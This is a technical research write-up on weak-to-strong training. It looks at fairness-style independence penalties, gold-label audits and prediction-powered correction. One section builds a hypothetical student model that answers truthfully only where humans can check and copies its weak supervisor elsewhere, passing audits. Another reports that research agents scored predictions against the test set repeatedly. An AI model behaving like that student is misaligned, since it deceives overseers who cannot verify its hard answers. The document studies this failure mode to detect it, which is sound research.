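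The experiments used simpler versions of the paper's method on four tasks. The comparison method used all the training data for both purposes, while the paper's method split it in half. The table gives test results from one version, averaged over 100 random splits. A violation of zero or less means the model respected every limit.

| Task | Largest violation, shared data | Largest violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
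|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income (Adult) | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Using separate data brought the violations closer to zero or below it on three of the four tasks, but raised error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Part of that increase is probably due to training the model on half as much data. A weak-to-strong student would still have all its weak labels, so its error might rise less. The reoffending task is the most relevant because its limits concern true positive rates, one of the two rates that equalized odds covers. The neural networks in these tests had only 50 hidden units, though Cotter and colleagues chose them because they were large enough to overfit.

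For a student, this would mean dividing the gold subset in two, using the first part to compute gradients and the second to set the size of the penalty. If the student memorizes the first part, the gap measured on the second will stay large and the penalty will grow. But a larger penalty cannot fix the problem, because it changes the student's training only on the inputs it has memorized. The guarantee has the same limitation. It ensures that the second dataset gives an accurate picture of new data, but getting the violations close to zero requires further assumptions, including that what the model learns on the first dataset generalizes well enough.

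### Ways to limit memorization

The simplest safeguard is to keep some gold labels out of training and use them for an audit. If the supervisor is wrong on about 20 of 100 held-out inputs, a student that has memorized the gold answers and copies its supervisor elsewhere would repeat all of those mistakes, and the audit would easily reveal it. The audit gets less reliable if researchers also use its labels to choose among many students.

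Using each gold label only once would prevent memorization from hiding a gap, because the penalty would measure the student's output before the student could learn the answer. But 500 labels fill fewer than eight batches of 64, whereas Beutel and colleagues' adversary went through its smallest set, which also had 500 examples, thousands of times. A single pass would probably work only for a student that already nearly satisfies the condition, or for a project with tens of thousands of gold labels.

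Early stopping has a similar problem. This method tracks the gap on held-out gold inputs and stops training when that gap begins to rise while the gap on the training inputs is still falling. With 250 held-out labels, the standard error in each class is about 7 percentage points for an 88% accurate student, so a real turning point would be hard to distinguish from noise. If training stops too early, the penalty may not have had time to change much.

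Limiting the number of weights that the penalty can change has better experimental support. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), Mao, Deng and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, with sex as the protected attribute. Blond men made up about 1% of the images. The table shows the larger of the two equalized-odds gaps, in percentage points.

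| Weights trained | Data | Penalty | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full training set | Yes | 0.0 | 49.9 |
| Last layer | Validation set | No | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Last layer | Validation set | Yes | 17.7 | 15.3 |
| Last layer | Balanced set | No | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| Last layer | Balanced set | Yes | 3.1 | 10.7 |

When the penalty could change every weight, the network looked perfectly fair in training but had a gap of 50 points in the test. Training only the last layer brought the training and test gaps much closer together. Much of the improvement came from the balanced set, which had equal numbers of all four combinations of hair color and sex, but the penalty helped further. Together, the balanced set and the penalty lowered weighted accuracy from 91.3% to 89.2%.

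On a second task, judging whether a person is over 35, the last-layer penalty without balancing left a gap of 14.0 points, about the same as the 14.1 from training the whole network. Adding balancing reduced the gap to 2.6. Mao and colleagues also repeated the hair-color test with a network whose other layers had learned only from general photographs, which is more like a pretrained student. The gap for this network was 41.2 points without balancing or a penalty, 11.4 with balancing alone and 6.2 with both.

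Whether training only the last layer prevents memorization depends heavily on the number of labels. The balanced set for the hair-color task had 6,276 images, and the last layer of the network, ResNet-18, takes 512 features as input. A language model's last layer may take 4,000 or more, enough to fit almost any 500 gold answers exactly. Training only the last layer would therefore not prevent such a student from memorizing them. Researchers would have to restrict the layer further, perhaps to a few dozen combinations of features.

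### When people can check only the easier inputs

All these safeguards assume that the inputs with gold labels are representative of the rest. They probably are not in the situation that motivates weak-to-strong research, because people can provide gold labels only for inputs they are able to check. They can determine the true answer to a short arithmetic problem, for example, but perhaps not whether a long proof is valid. Collecting more gold labels of the same kind would not make the gold inputs representative.

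The supervisor's error rates, P(W|Y), are likely to differ between inputs with gold labels and inputs without them. Suppose the supervisor judges proofs, and only the short ones have gold labels. It is right about 95% of the short proofs, valid or invalid. On long proofs it accepts 90% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones, because it cannot find the flaw. Even if the student's representation satisfies the independence condition on long proofs, the probability that the supervisor accepts a proof ranges from 60% for one that is certainly invalid to 90% for one that is certainly valid. A student that matches these probabilities and uses the 50% cutoff estimated from the gold labels will accept every long proof, when the right cutoff is 75%.

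The supervisor may also make a different kind of mistake on inputs without gold labels. On short proofs its errors might be slips, such as misreading a sign, while on long ones it might accept wrong proofs because they are written confidently. A penalty that trains the student not to copy slips does not train it to ignore confident writing if such writing never misled the supervisor on a gold input. The student could satisfy the condition on short proofs and violate it completely on long ones, because each probability in the condition refers to only one population.

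Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give an assumption that would connect the two. In the notation used here, an equalized-odds gap stays the same if

P(X | W, Y, gold) = P(X | W, Y, not gold)

This means that the gold inputs must be typical of all inputs with the same weak label and true answer. The supervisor's accuracy may still differ between the gold inputs and the rest. Choosing gold inputs by their weak label meets this requirement, but choosing them because they are easy to check does not, since the short valid proofs that the supervisor rejects differ from the long valid ones it rejects. It would be enough for the equation to hold for the features that determine the student's answer, but nobody can test that directly without gold labels for the harder inputs.

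### A student that is truthful only where people can check

A student that takes advantage of this is easy to construct. Suppose people can check 4,000 of 10,000 inputs, and the supervisor is right on 95% of those and 70% of the rest, which makes it right on 80% overall. One student gives the true answer on every checkable input and copies the supervisor on the others. An honest student is right on 99% of the checkable inputs and 85% of the others, and within each group its errors are independent of the supervisor's given the true class.

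| | Right, checkable (4,000) | Right, not checkable (6,000) | Agreement with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3,800 | 4,200 | 100% |
| Student that copies where unchecked | 4,000 | 4,200 | 98% |
| Honest student | 3,960 | 5,100 | 76% |

The copying student gives 860 fewer correct answers than the honest one, but it matches the weak labels far better and incurs no penalty. Because it answers checkable questions correctly, it would pass an audit on fresh gold labels and would fool any adversary that sees its answers on checkable inputs. Unlike the obfuscated simulators in the ELK contest, it can do this without concealing anything.

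The student has to recognize which inputs people can check, but length, topic and the number of reasoning steps would often be enough for that. Training does not have to give it any information about people's abilities. The penalty applies only to easier inputs, while the weak-label loss applies to all inputs, so a student that learns to behave differently on easy and hard inputs gets a lower total loss than one that is truthful on both.

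Some copying can be detected without more gold labels. As noted earlier, a student that satisfies the condition on a yes-or-no task cannot agree with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is no more accurate on uncheckable inputs than on checkable ones, where it is right 95% of the time, then agreement above 95% on the uncheckable inputs is a sign of copying. This student agrees with its supervisor on all of them, so it exceeds the limit, but a student that copied only some of the time could stay below it.

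The penalty's effect might carry over to inputs without gold labels if pretraining has already given the student a general ability to tell true from false. Learning to be truthful on easy inputs might then bring out this ability on all inputs, because one general rule is simpler than two separate ones. This is an empirical question, and the available evidence comes from other settings.

### Fairness in new populations

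Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, created prediction tasks from US census data for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, adjusted it to satisfy demographic parity between racial groups in one state, and tested it in the other 49. The results were unpredictable, and a model that satisfied parity in its own state could violate it in another.

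Changes over time did much less harm. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its departure from parity stayed almost constant, whether or not it had been adjusted for fairness. Its departure from equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates and is therefore closer to the conditional penalty, was generally stable too. Ding and colleagues do not know why time mattered less than place.

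This difference suggests the source of the gold labels matters. If the student makes forecasts, the gold subset could be past questions whose outcomes are now known, and the change from gold inputs to new ones might be modest. The change from short proofs to long ones is probably more like moving to another state, or worse.

Schrouff and colleagues found larger failures in medicine. They trained a model to recognize skin conditions on about 12,000 cases from two US states. On other cases from the same source, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The patients' ages, the frequency of each condition and the images had all changed, which violated every assumption that would have preserved fairness.

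Schrouff and colleagues' second example is more relevant because they enforced equalized odds. They trained a model on general and surgical units to predict, from the first 24 hours of hospital records, whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They then adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups and tested it on cardiac units.

| | General and surgical units | Cardiac units |
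|---|---|---|
| Equalized-odds violation after adjustment | 0.00001 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy gap between age groups, before | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| Accuracy gap between age groups, after | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

Enforcing the condition in the general units roughly tripled the violation in the cardiac units, which had been 0.05. The original model had performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units, so a correction designed for one could easily be wrong for the other. A weak-to-strong penalty could do similar damage if the student learned to contradict a cue that misleads the supervisor on easy inputs, because the student would then lose accuracy on hard inputs where the same cue is reliable.

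Both studies adjusted predictions after they were made, rather than training against an adversary. A strong student trained that way might learn something more general than a correction to its outputs. These results therefore show that transfer can fail, but not how often it would fail for such a student.

### Training on easy questions with true labels

The most relevant recent evidence from language models concerns easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model learns from labeled easy questions and then answers harder ones. Earlier studies found that this works well on standard datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that those datasets are too favorable, partly because truth is usually their most prominent feature. They tested easy-to-hard generalization alongside unsupervised methods,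 which use no true labels.

For their easy-to-hard method, Canavan and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. They trained it to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks, including choosing which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem is correct.

In one version of the mathematics task, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion matters more because it is more salient to the model. Of these features, the opinion is also the most similar to a supervisor's label,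 since both represent what somebody believes.

Another task used statements by politicians, each with a factual rating and a political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, the answers from almost every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, matched political leaning better than they matched the facts. The only exceptions were methods that combined many unsupervised probes. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, also reports that one unsupervised method, given political questions with no objective answer, came to classify all the liberal answers as correct.

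One result favors transfer. The task was to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, with few or no malicious examples in the unlabeled training data. With Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of two open language models, the probe trained on number comparisons scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time. None of the unsupervised methods exceeded 75%. With the 8B model, the number-comparison probe reached only 67%, so this kind of transfer may improve with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

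Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models or test weak-to-strong methods. Their probe was trained on number comparisons, which contain no examples of a person being wrong, so nothing in its training separated truth from opinion. The conditional penalty has an advantage here, because every supervisor mistake in the gold subset is an example where the two differ. This advantage shrinks as the gold inputs get easier. A supervisor that is right on 99% of them makes only about five mistakes in 500, which may be too few to teach the student anything about the difference.

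### Testing for transfer with a few hard labels

Researchers could measure transfer within the gold subset by sorting it by difficulty, applying the penalty only to the easier half, and then comparing error rates on the harder half. A student that learned to be truthful only where the penalty applied would show a gap on the harder inputs. A small gap would be some evidence that the training generalizes, although the step from moderately hard inputs to uncheckable ones could still be larger than any step in the test.

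A better test requires true answers for a few of the hardest inputs, even if each takes experts weeks to establish. Very few such answers are needed to detect complete imitation. In the example with 6,000 uncheckable inputs, 20 randomly chosen ones would contain about six supervisor mistakes, and the copying student would repeat all six. A student with an independent 15% error rate would repeat all six about once in 90,000 tries. Even if the inputs the supervisor got wrong were also harder for that student, raising its error rate on them to 50%, it would repeat all six only about once in 64 tries.

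## Estimating the missing truth so that unlabeled inputs can be used

Outside the gold subset, the penalty lacks only the true answer Y. With an estimate Ŷ, the adversary could learn from thousands of supervisor errors instead of dozens, and the student would have far more inputs to memorize. The most convenient estimates come from the student or the supervisor, but neither works.

### Two circular estimates

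The penalty is zero for every student if the student's own answer serves as the estimate of the truth, a natural choice because the student is usually the most capable model available. The adversary then receives the same answer as both the student's output and the estimated truth, so the output gives it no extra help in predicting the weak label. Using the weak label as the estimate also makes the penalty zero, because the adversary already has the label it is meant to predict.

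The table shows both cases for the correlated student from the running example. Each row covers only the inputs whose true or estimated answer is yes.

| Stand-in for the truth | Student says yes where weak label is yes | Student says yes where weak label is no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer Y | 388 of 400 (97%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | 45 points |
| Student's answer S | 436 of 436 (100%) | 64 of 64 (100%) | 0 points |
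| Weak label W | 436 of 500 (87%) | No such inputs | Nothing to compare |

Using W as the estimate of the true answer also counts the supervisor's errors as correct. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose the supervisor makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and several students get everything right that it gets right and also correct some of its mistakes. A student that corrects 50 agrees with 95% of the weak labels, while a perfect student agrees with only 80% and is ranked last.

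Most real estimates would be only partly circular. Suppose Ŷ comes from a model that repeats half of the supervisor's mistakes and makes no others. Among inputs with an estimated yes, a perfect student predicts yes for 400 of the 450 with a weak yes and for all 50 with a weak no. Its predictions therefore seem negatively correlated with the weak labels, and the penalty pushes it toward those labels, including the wrong ones.

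An estimate whose mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor causes the opposite problem. Suppose Ŷ is right on a random 88% of inputs. Among inputs where Ŷ is yes, a perfect student predicts yes on 97% of those the supervisor labels yes, but on only 65% of those it labels no. Errors in the gold labels produce the same kind of false gap, but here it is 32 points wide. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) similarly concludes that, in statistics generally, treating predictions as real data gives valid results only under very strong assumptions, such as a prediction model that exactly matches the true relationship between inputs and outcomes.

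### Calibrating the student's probabilities

Ji and colleagues use the gold labels to learn how far to trust a model's own probabilities, separately for each group. In weak-to-strong training, the groups would be the inputs with a weak yes and the inputs with a weak no. The method would then work as follows:

1. For each weak label, fit a curve that converts the student's probability of yes into the actual chance that the answer is yes. The curve has three adjustable numbers, and a shared prior lets each group borrow information from the other.
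2. Apply the curves to every input without a gold label.
3. Calculate the student's error rates from the gold labels and these estimated chances together.
4. Repeat the calculation with many plausible curves. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty.

This avoids the circularity because the gold labels determine the probability of Y given each combination of S and W. When the correlated student and its supervisor both output yes, the true answer is yes 89% of the time. The figure is 81% when only the student outputs yes, 19% when only the supervisor does, and 11% when neither does. Weighting every input by these probabilities recovers the rates of 97% and 52% exactly.

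The gains were large when labels were scarce. Ji and colleagues estimated the gap in a small neural network's accuracy between women and men on the Adult income task. With 10 labels, the average error was 19.7 percentage points using the labels alone and 5.1 with the unlabeled data. For the gap in true positive rates, which is closer to what the conditional penalty measures, 200 labels gave an average error of 16.3 points alone and 4.3 with unlabeled data. A Bayesian estimate from the labels alone was still off by 14.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the unlabeled data. There were a few exceptions, such as the German credit data, where the error in the true-positive gap between women and men rose from 0.7 points to 1.6 for the same kind of network.

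The prior assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly right, which is risky for a student trained to match weak labels. If the correlated student were 99.9% confident in every answer, including the mistakes it copied, trusting its probabilities would be almost the same as using S as the truth. The measured gap would be under 1 point until the gold labels corrected the curves.

Ji and colleagues also found that their uncertainty ranges became too narrow as labels increased, probably because the curves had the wrong shape. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) tested the method in simulations where its assumptions failed. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labels but less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate that understated the gap.

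Their alternative fits a more flexible regression in each group, with the model's probability and its yes-or-no decision as separate terms. Including both terms keeps the final estimate from being systematically wrong in large samples, even if the regression describes the data poorly. They applied it to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge notes, with 872 gold labels and 28,766 unlabeled patients. The variance of the estimated gap in true positive rates between white and non-white patients fell by at least 43.5%.

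The running example gives a similar figure for the correlated student. With 500 gold labels, adding unlimited unlabeled inputs would reduce the standard error of its gap within each class from 7.2 points to 5.4, a 44% reduction in variance. For the independent student, the standard error would fall only from 5.1 points to 4.7. Unlabeled inputs therefore make estimates from 500 gold labels more precise, but never as precise as estimates from 5,000.

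### Correcting the estimates with gold labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach that makes no assumption about how good the estimates are. They calculate a quantity from the estimated labels, then subtract the error that the gold inputs reveal. For the student's overall error rate, the formula is

error rate = (1/N) Σ [S ≠ Ŷ] − (1/n) Σ ([S ≠ Ŷ] − [S ≠ Y])

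The first sum runs over the N inputs without gold labels and the second over the n gold inputs. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The 95% interval is

± 1.96 √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where V₁ is the variance of the difference in the second sum and V₂ is the variance of [S ≠ Ŷ]. Since N is large, the width depends mostly on V₁, which is small when the estimates are nearly always right.

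Suppose there are 500 inputs with gold labels and 50,000 without, and the student's true error rate is 12%. With the gold labels alone, the confidence interval for the error rate is ±2.8 points. The table shows the effect of adding estimated answers of different quality for the unlabeled inputs, when the mistakes in those estimates are independent of the student's.

| Accuracy of Ŷ | Error rate before correction | Interval after correction | Interval with tuning |
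|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.8% | ±2.0 | ±1.7 |
| 88% | 21.1% | ±3.0 | ±2.3 |
| 80% | 27.2% | ±3.7 | ±2.6 |

The correction brings the expected result back to 12% in every row, but the interval narrows only if the estimates are slightly more accurate than the student. The last column uses a refinement from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), which multiplies the contribution of the estimates by a weight chosen from the data. This weight falls toward zero when the estimates are poor. In large samples, the result is never worse than using the gold labels alone.

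Circular estimates neither harm nor help this formula. If Ŷ equals S, the student's answers always match the estimate, and the formula reduces to the error rate on the gold inputs. If Ŷ equals W, the interval for the correlated student widens to ±3.9 points, and tuning narrows it to almost exactly the width that the gold labels give alone.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the model supplying the estimates is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is discouraging for weak-to-strong training, where the student is supposed to be the best model available.

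The reduction in labels also varied across scientific applications. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues needed 189 labeled images with their method and 449 without it. In a study of income and health insurance, they needed 5,569 labels with the method and 6,653 without it. In every application, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the correct value.

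The basic method requires a prediction model that was not trained on the gold labels used for the correction. A project with few gold labels may need them for both training and correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) rotates which labels are used for each, and finds that this gives narrower intervals than setting aside a fixed share for training.

The conditional penalty uses the student's error rate within each combination of Y and W, not the overall rate, and each of these rates is a ratio of two averages. For example, one group is the inputs where the true answer is yes and the weak label is no. The student's error rate in this group is the share of all inputs that are in the group and that the student gets wrong, divided by the share of all inputs that are in the group. The correction applies to both averages.

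### From a measurement to a training signal

The calibration methods are suited only to measurement, because their curves describe one student. If the curves stayed fixed during training, the student could reduce the measured gap by changing its confidence without correcting any mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that, when comparing models, a calibration that corrects a judge's errors for one model may not hold equally well for another. Refitting the curves after every update would help, but it is safer to measure the gap occasionally and use the result to adjust the penalty's weight.

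The prediction-powered correction can supply a gradient if Ŷ comes from a separate, frozen model. Let s be the student's probability of yes, y the gold label and ŷ the estimated chance of yes. Among inputs with a given weak label, the student's rate of yes on true yeses is approximately

[avg(ŷs) + avg_gold((y − ŷ)s)] / [avg(ŷ) + avg_gold(y − ŷ)]

The averages marked "gold" use only the gold inputs, and the other averages use the remaining inputs. Subtracting the rate for a weak no from the rate for a weak yes gives one of the two differences in the direct penalty described earlier. The formula for true noes is the same, with y and ŷ replaced by 1 − y and 1 − ŷ. Every input now affects the penalty, and the gold labels correct the estimates' average error. Published work has applied this kind of correction to ordinary training losses, but apparently not to an independence penalty.

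*Don't fear the unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) corrects the loss in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains partly on labels it has estimated itself. The correction adds a term for the unlabeled data and subtracts the same term calculated on the labeled data, so the loss is correct on average. In the paper's tests, the corrected methods were never worse than the originals, generally gave better-calibrated probabilities and were sometimes much more accurate. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) makes a similar correction to labels from a teacher model. It proves that, under certain conditions, the true solution is a local minimum of the corrected loss but not of the usual one.

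A large student can exploit such a correction by memorizing the gold inputs. *DeDPO* (2026), which trains image generators on human preferences, shows that the correction amounts to giving each labeled example a new target. The target is the estimated label plus a multiple of the difference between the true and estimated labels. The multiplier is the total number of examples divided by the number of labeled ones, so it is 20 with 500 gold labels among 10,000 inputs. If the estimate is 0 and the truth is 1, the student's target is 20, although its output cannot exceed 1. With a log loss, a student that memorizes this input can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident there, without changing its answers elsewhere.

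A related weakness is that the corrected penalty is accurate only if the student treats gold inputs like other inputs, and training on the gold inputs can make it treat them differently.

### Modeling where the supervisor goes wrong

One of the methods that Anthropic's Claude agents found in the project described earlier avoids gold labels altogether. It estimates the truth from the weak labels and the strong model's own opinion, then trains the student on the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call it EM posterior. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting a model to them. On a task where the model must judge which of two chatbot replies is better, the steps are:

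1. Ask the strong model, before any fine-tuning, to choose between the replies. Use several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it favors one reply each time.
2. Describe each comparison by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether it agrees with the weak label.
3. Fit a model of the supervisor's error rates as a function of these features. Since the true answers are unknown, choose the values that make the observed weak labels most probable.
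4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's preference with the weak label, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. Adjust how confident the resulting probabilities are.
5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and recalculate the probabilities. Do this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak label favors B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on comparisons like this one, the chance for A falls to 21%. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 61%, so the student's target still favors A despite the weak label.

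With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one, the method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, compared with the human researchers' 0.23. The agents' scores may be somewhat high because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. True labels therefore helped the agents choose among methods, though the method itself never trains on them.

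Wen and colleagues then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production data about which replies people find helpful. Their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute the lack of a clear gain to the first step, where the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

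EM posterior has no adversary and does not require the student's errors to be independent of the supervisor's. It is evidence that modeling a supervisor's errors can help on at least one dataset, but it is not evidence that the conditional penalty would help.

Its probabilities could serve as Ŷ for the penalty, but only for a student that did not train on them. A student that matched them closely would have S nearly equal to Ŷ, which is the first circular case again. A better version might calculate the probabilities once, from the untuned strong model and the weak labels. It would fit the supervisor's error rates on the gold subset, where both W and Y are known. The error model has only ten coefficients, so a few hundred gold labels might be enough. The prediction-powered correction could then remove some of the remaining bias. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

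### Inputs unlike the gold ones

The methods that rely on gold labels assume that the inputs with gold labels are representative of the rest. Gao and Gronsbell's estimator allows the gold subset to be chosen at random within each weak label, so it does no harm to gold-label more of the inputs that the weak supervisor labeled "no". Ji and colleagues assume that the labeled and unlabeled inputs come from the same population. If the student's probabilities are less reliable on long proofs than on short ones, curves fitted to short proofs will be wrong for long ones.

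Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend their method to two kinds of difference between the populations. In the first, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer for a given input does not. The researcher must know how much more or less common each kind of input is in the new population, and every kind must have some chance of appearing in the gold subset. In the second, the share of each true class changes but the inputs within a class look the same. They used this version to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013. Neither version applies when the gold subset contains only inputs people can check.

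The correction can then give false confidence. In the earlier example, the student is truthful on 4,000 checkable inputs and copies its supervisor on the other 6,000, where the supervisor is wrong 1,800 times. Suppose Ŷ is right on every checkable input but repeats 1,200 of those mistakes. The gold inputs show no errors in Ŷ, so the correction subtracts nothing. The formula estimates the student's error rate on the uncheckable inputs at 10%, with an interval of ±0.8 points, but the true rate is 30%.

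EM posterior uses no gold inputs, so it doesn't require them to resemble the rest. It assumes instead that the strong model's predictions lean toward the truth on inputs that people cannot check. If the model has picked up a human misconception in pretraining, its errors and the supervisor's will reinforce each other. For example, if the model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 70% and a supervisor with an estimated reliability of 90% gives the same answer, the probability rises to 95%.

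## Whether the gold labels are better used as ordinary training labels

The penalty uses gold labels to check whether the student depends on its supervisor, but the student could also train on these correct answers directly. A fair test of the penalty should compare two students that start from the same pretrained model and receive the same weak labels and the same number of gold labels. One trains with the penalty, and the other uses the gold labels as ordinary training labels. Gold labels that researchers use to choose the penalty's weight or decide when to stop training count toward the total.

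Nobody appears to have compared using gold labels for the adversarial penalty with using them as ordinary training labels. Researchers who study noisy labels have compared other indirect uses of gold labels with training on them directly, and direct training usually did as well or better.

### Direct training against indirect methods

The closest comparison is *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which examined methods for learning from noisy labels, most of which came from simple hand-written rules. These methods trained on the noisy labels but relied on a separate set of clean labels, mainly to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Simply fine-tuning the same small language model, RoBERTa, on the clean labels beat all the more elaborate methods in almost every case across eight datasets.

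Some of those clean sets had thousands of labels, so they repeated the comparison with far fewer. With only 10 clean labels per class, direct fine-tuning was already ahead on most of the text classification tasks. For finding names in text, it sometimes needed more to get ahead, up to 400 labeled sentences on one dataset. Without any clean labels, the elaborate methods barely improved on the noisy labels.

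Zhu and colleagues then tried a simple two-stage method, fine-tuning the model on the noisy labels and then on the clean ones. It matched or beat the elaborate methods on every task, even when those methods were also followed by fine-tuning on clean labels. One of them, L2R, uses clean labels to set the weight of each noisy example, so, like the penalty, it uses them to shape how the model learns from the noisy labels. The second stage helped L2R less than the others and made it worse on two datasets. The model may have had little left to learn from the clean labels after L2R had used them once.

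Clean labels were most useful when they contradicted the noisy ones. Results were best when about half of the clean labels did so, and substantially worse when more than 70% agreed with the noisy labels. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, about 80% of a random gold subset will agree with it, which is outside the best range. With 500 gold labels, researchers could correct this by counting each of the roughly 100 supervisor errors four times, which gives errors and correct labels equal influence. The penalty should also have to beat this version of direct training.

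These tasks were fairly easy, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger Than You Think* that this made noisy labels look less useful than they are. They measured how many clean labels a model needs for training on those alone to match the best method that also uses noisy labels. The number was under 200 on four of six older datasets, but over 1,000 for sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and for sorting product reviews into 31 categories. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, the two-stage method was still 5% ahead when the clean labels ran out. Weak labels can therefore be worth keeping on harder tasks, but the method that made them useful there also trained directly on the clean labels.

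### Weak labels first, gold labels second

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the two-stage method in the weak-to-strong setting. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3 8B. They assigned made-up prices of $1 to a gold label and $0.10 to a weak label, meant only to represent the ratio between the two costs, then looked for the best way to spend a fixed budget. The table gives average accuracy on three yes-or-no tasks.

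| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, the best mixture contained about 135 gold labels and 1,200 weak ones. On a slightly different set of five tasks, Mallen and Belrose found that weak labels alone were best up to $64, a mixture from $256 to $512, and gold labels alone from $1,024. The table still has weak labels at $1,025, but they account for only about 4% of the money.

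Their explanation is that weak labels quickly move the student in roughly the right direction, after which more weak labels add little and it is better to buy gold ones. The advantage of mixing weak and gold labels shrank when a larger supervisor provided more accurate weak labels.

A project that might use the penalty already has a weak label for every input, so it only has to decide how to use the gold ones. With 500 gold labels, it would be near the range where the mixture did best. The baseline to beat is then a student trained on all the weak labels and then on the 500 gold ones.

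Larger students may need even fewer gold labels. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or 1,024 gold labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only 10 labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's earlier training may have made this test unusually easy for the model. Still, if a few gold labels can elicit a strong student's knowledge, a penalty has less to add.

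They also tried gold-labeling the inputs on which the student was least certain after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget but made no difference with larger budgets. Direct training allows more freedom than the penalty in choosing which inputs to label. Labeling mostly the inputs on which the student and supervisor disagree distorts the error rates that the penalty compares. In direct training, the same choice changes the mix of questions, but every gold label is still correct.

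### Gold labels for a probe or a prompt

Gold labels can also be used directly without changing most of the student. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, froze it, and trained a linear probe on its final activations with gold labels. The table shows average accuracy on a subset of their language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, true labels | 72% |
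| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels | 82% |

Training on the weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between a probe on the original model and full fine-tuning on true labels. The probe on the weakly trained student was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. Burns and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on flawed labels makes the truth easier to read from the activations, even though the model's answers repeat some of the labels' errors. They compare this with earlier work in which models trained on misleading cues gave very biased answers but still represented the correct concept well.

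If a student's activations already separate true answers from false ones, its imitation of the weak supervisor may come largely from how the last layer turns activations into answers. That layer can be retrained on the gold labels without an adversary.

The accuracies do not show how few gold labels such a probe needs. With only 500 labels, the probe could memorize the answers unless researchers restricted its features, as with the last-layer training described earlier.

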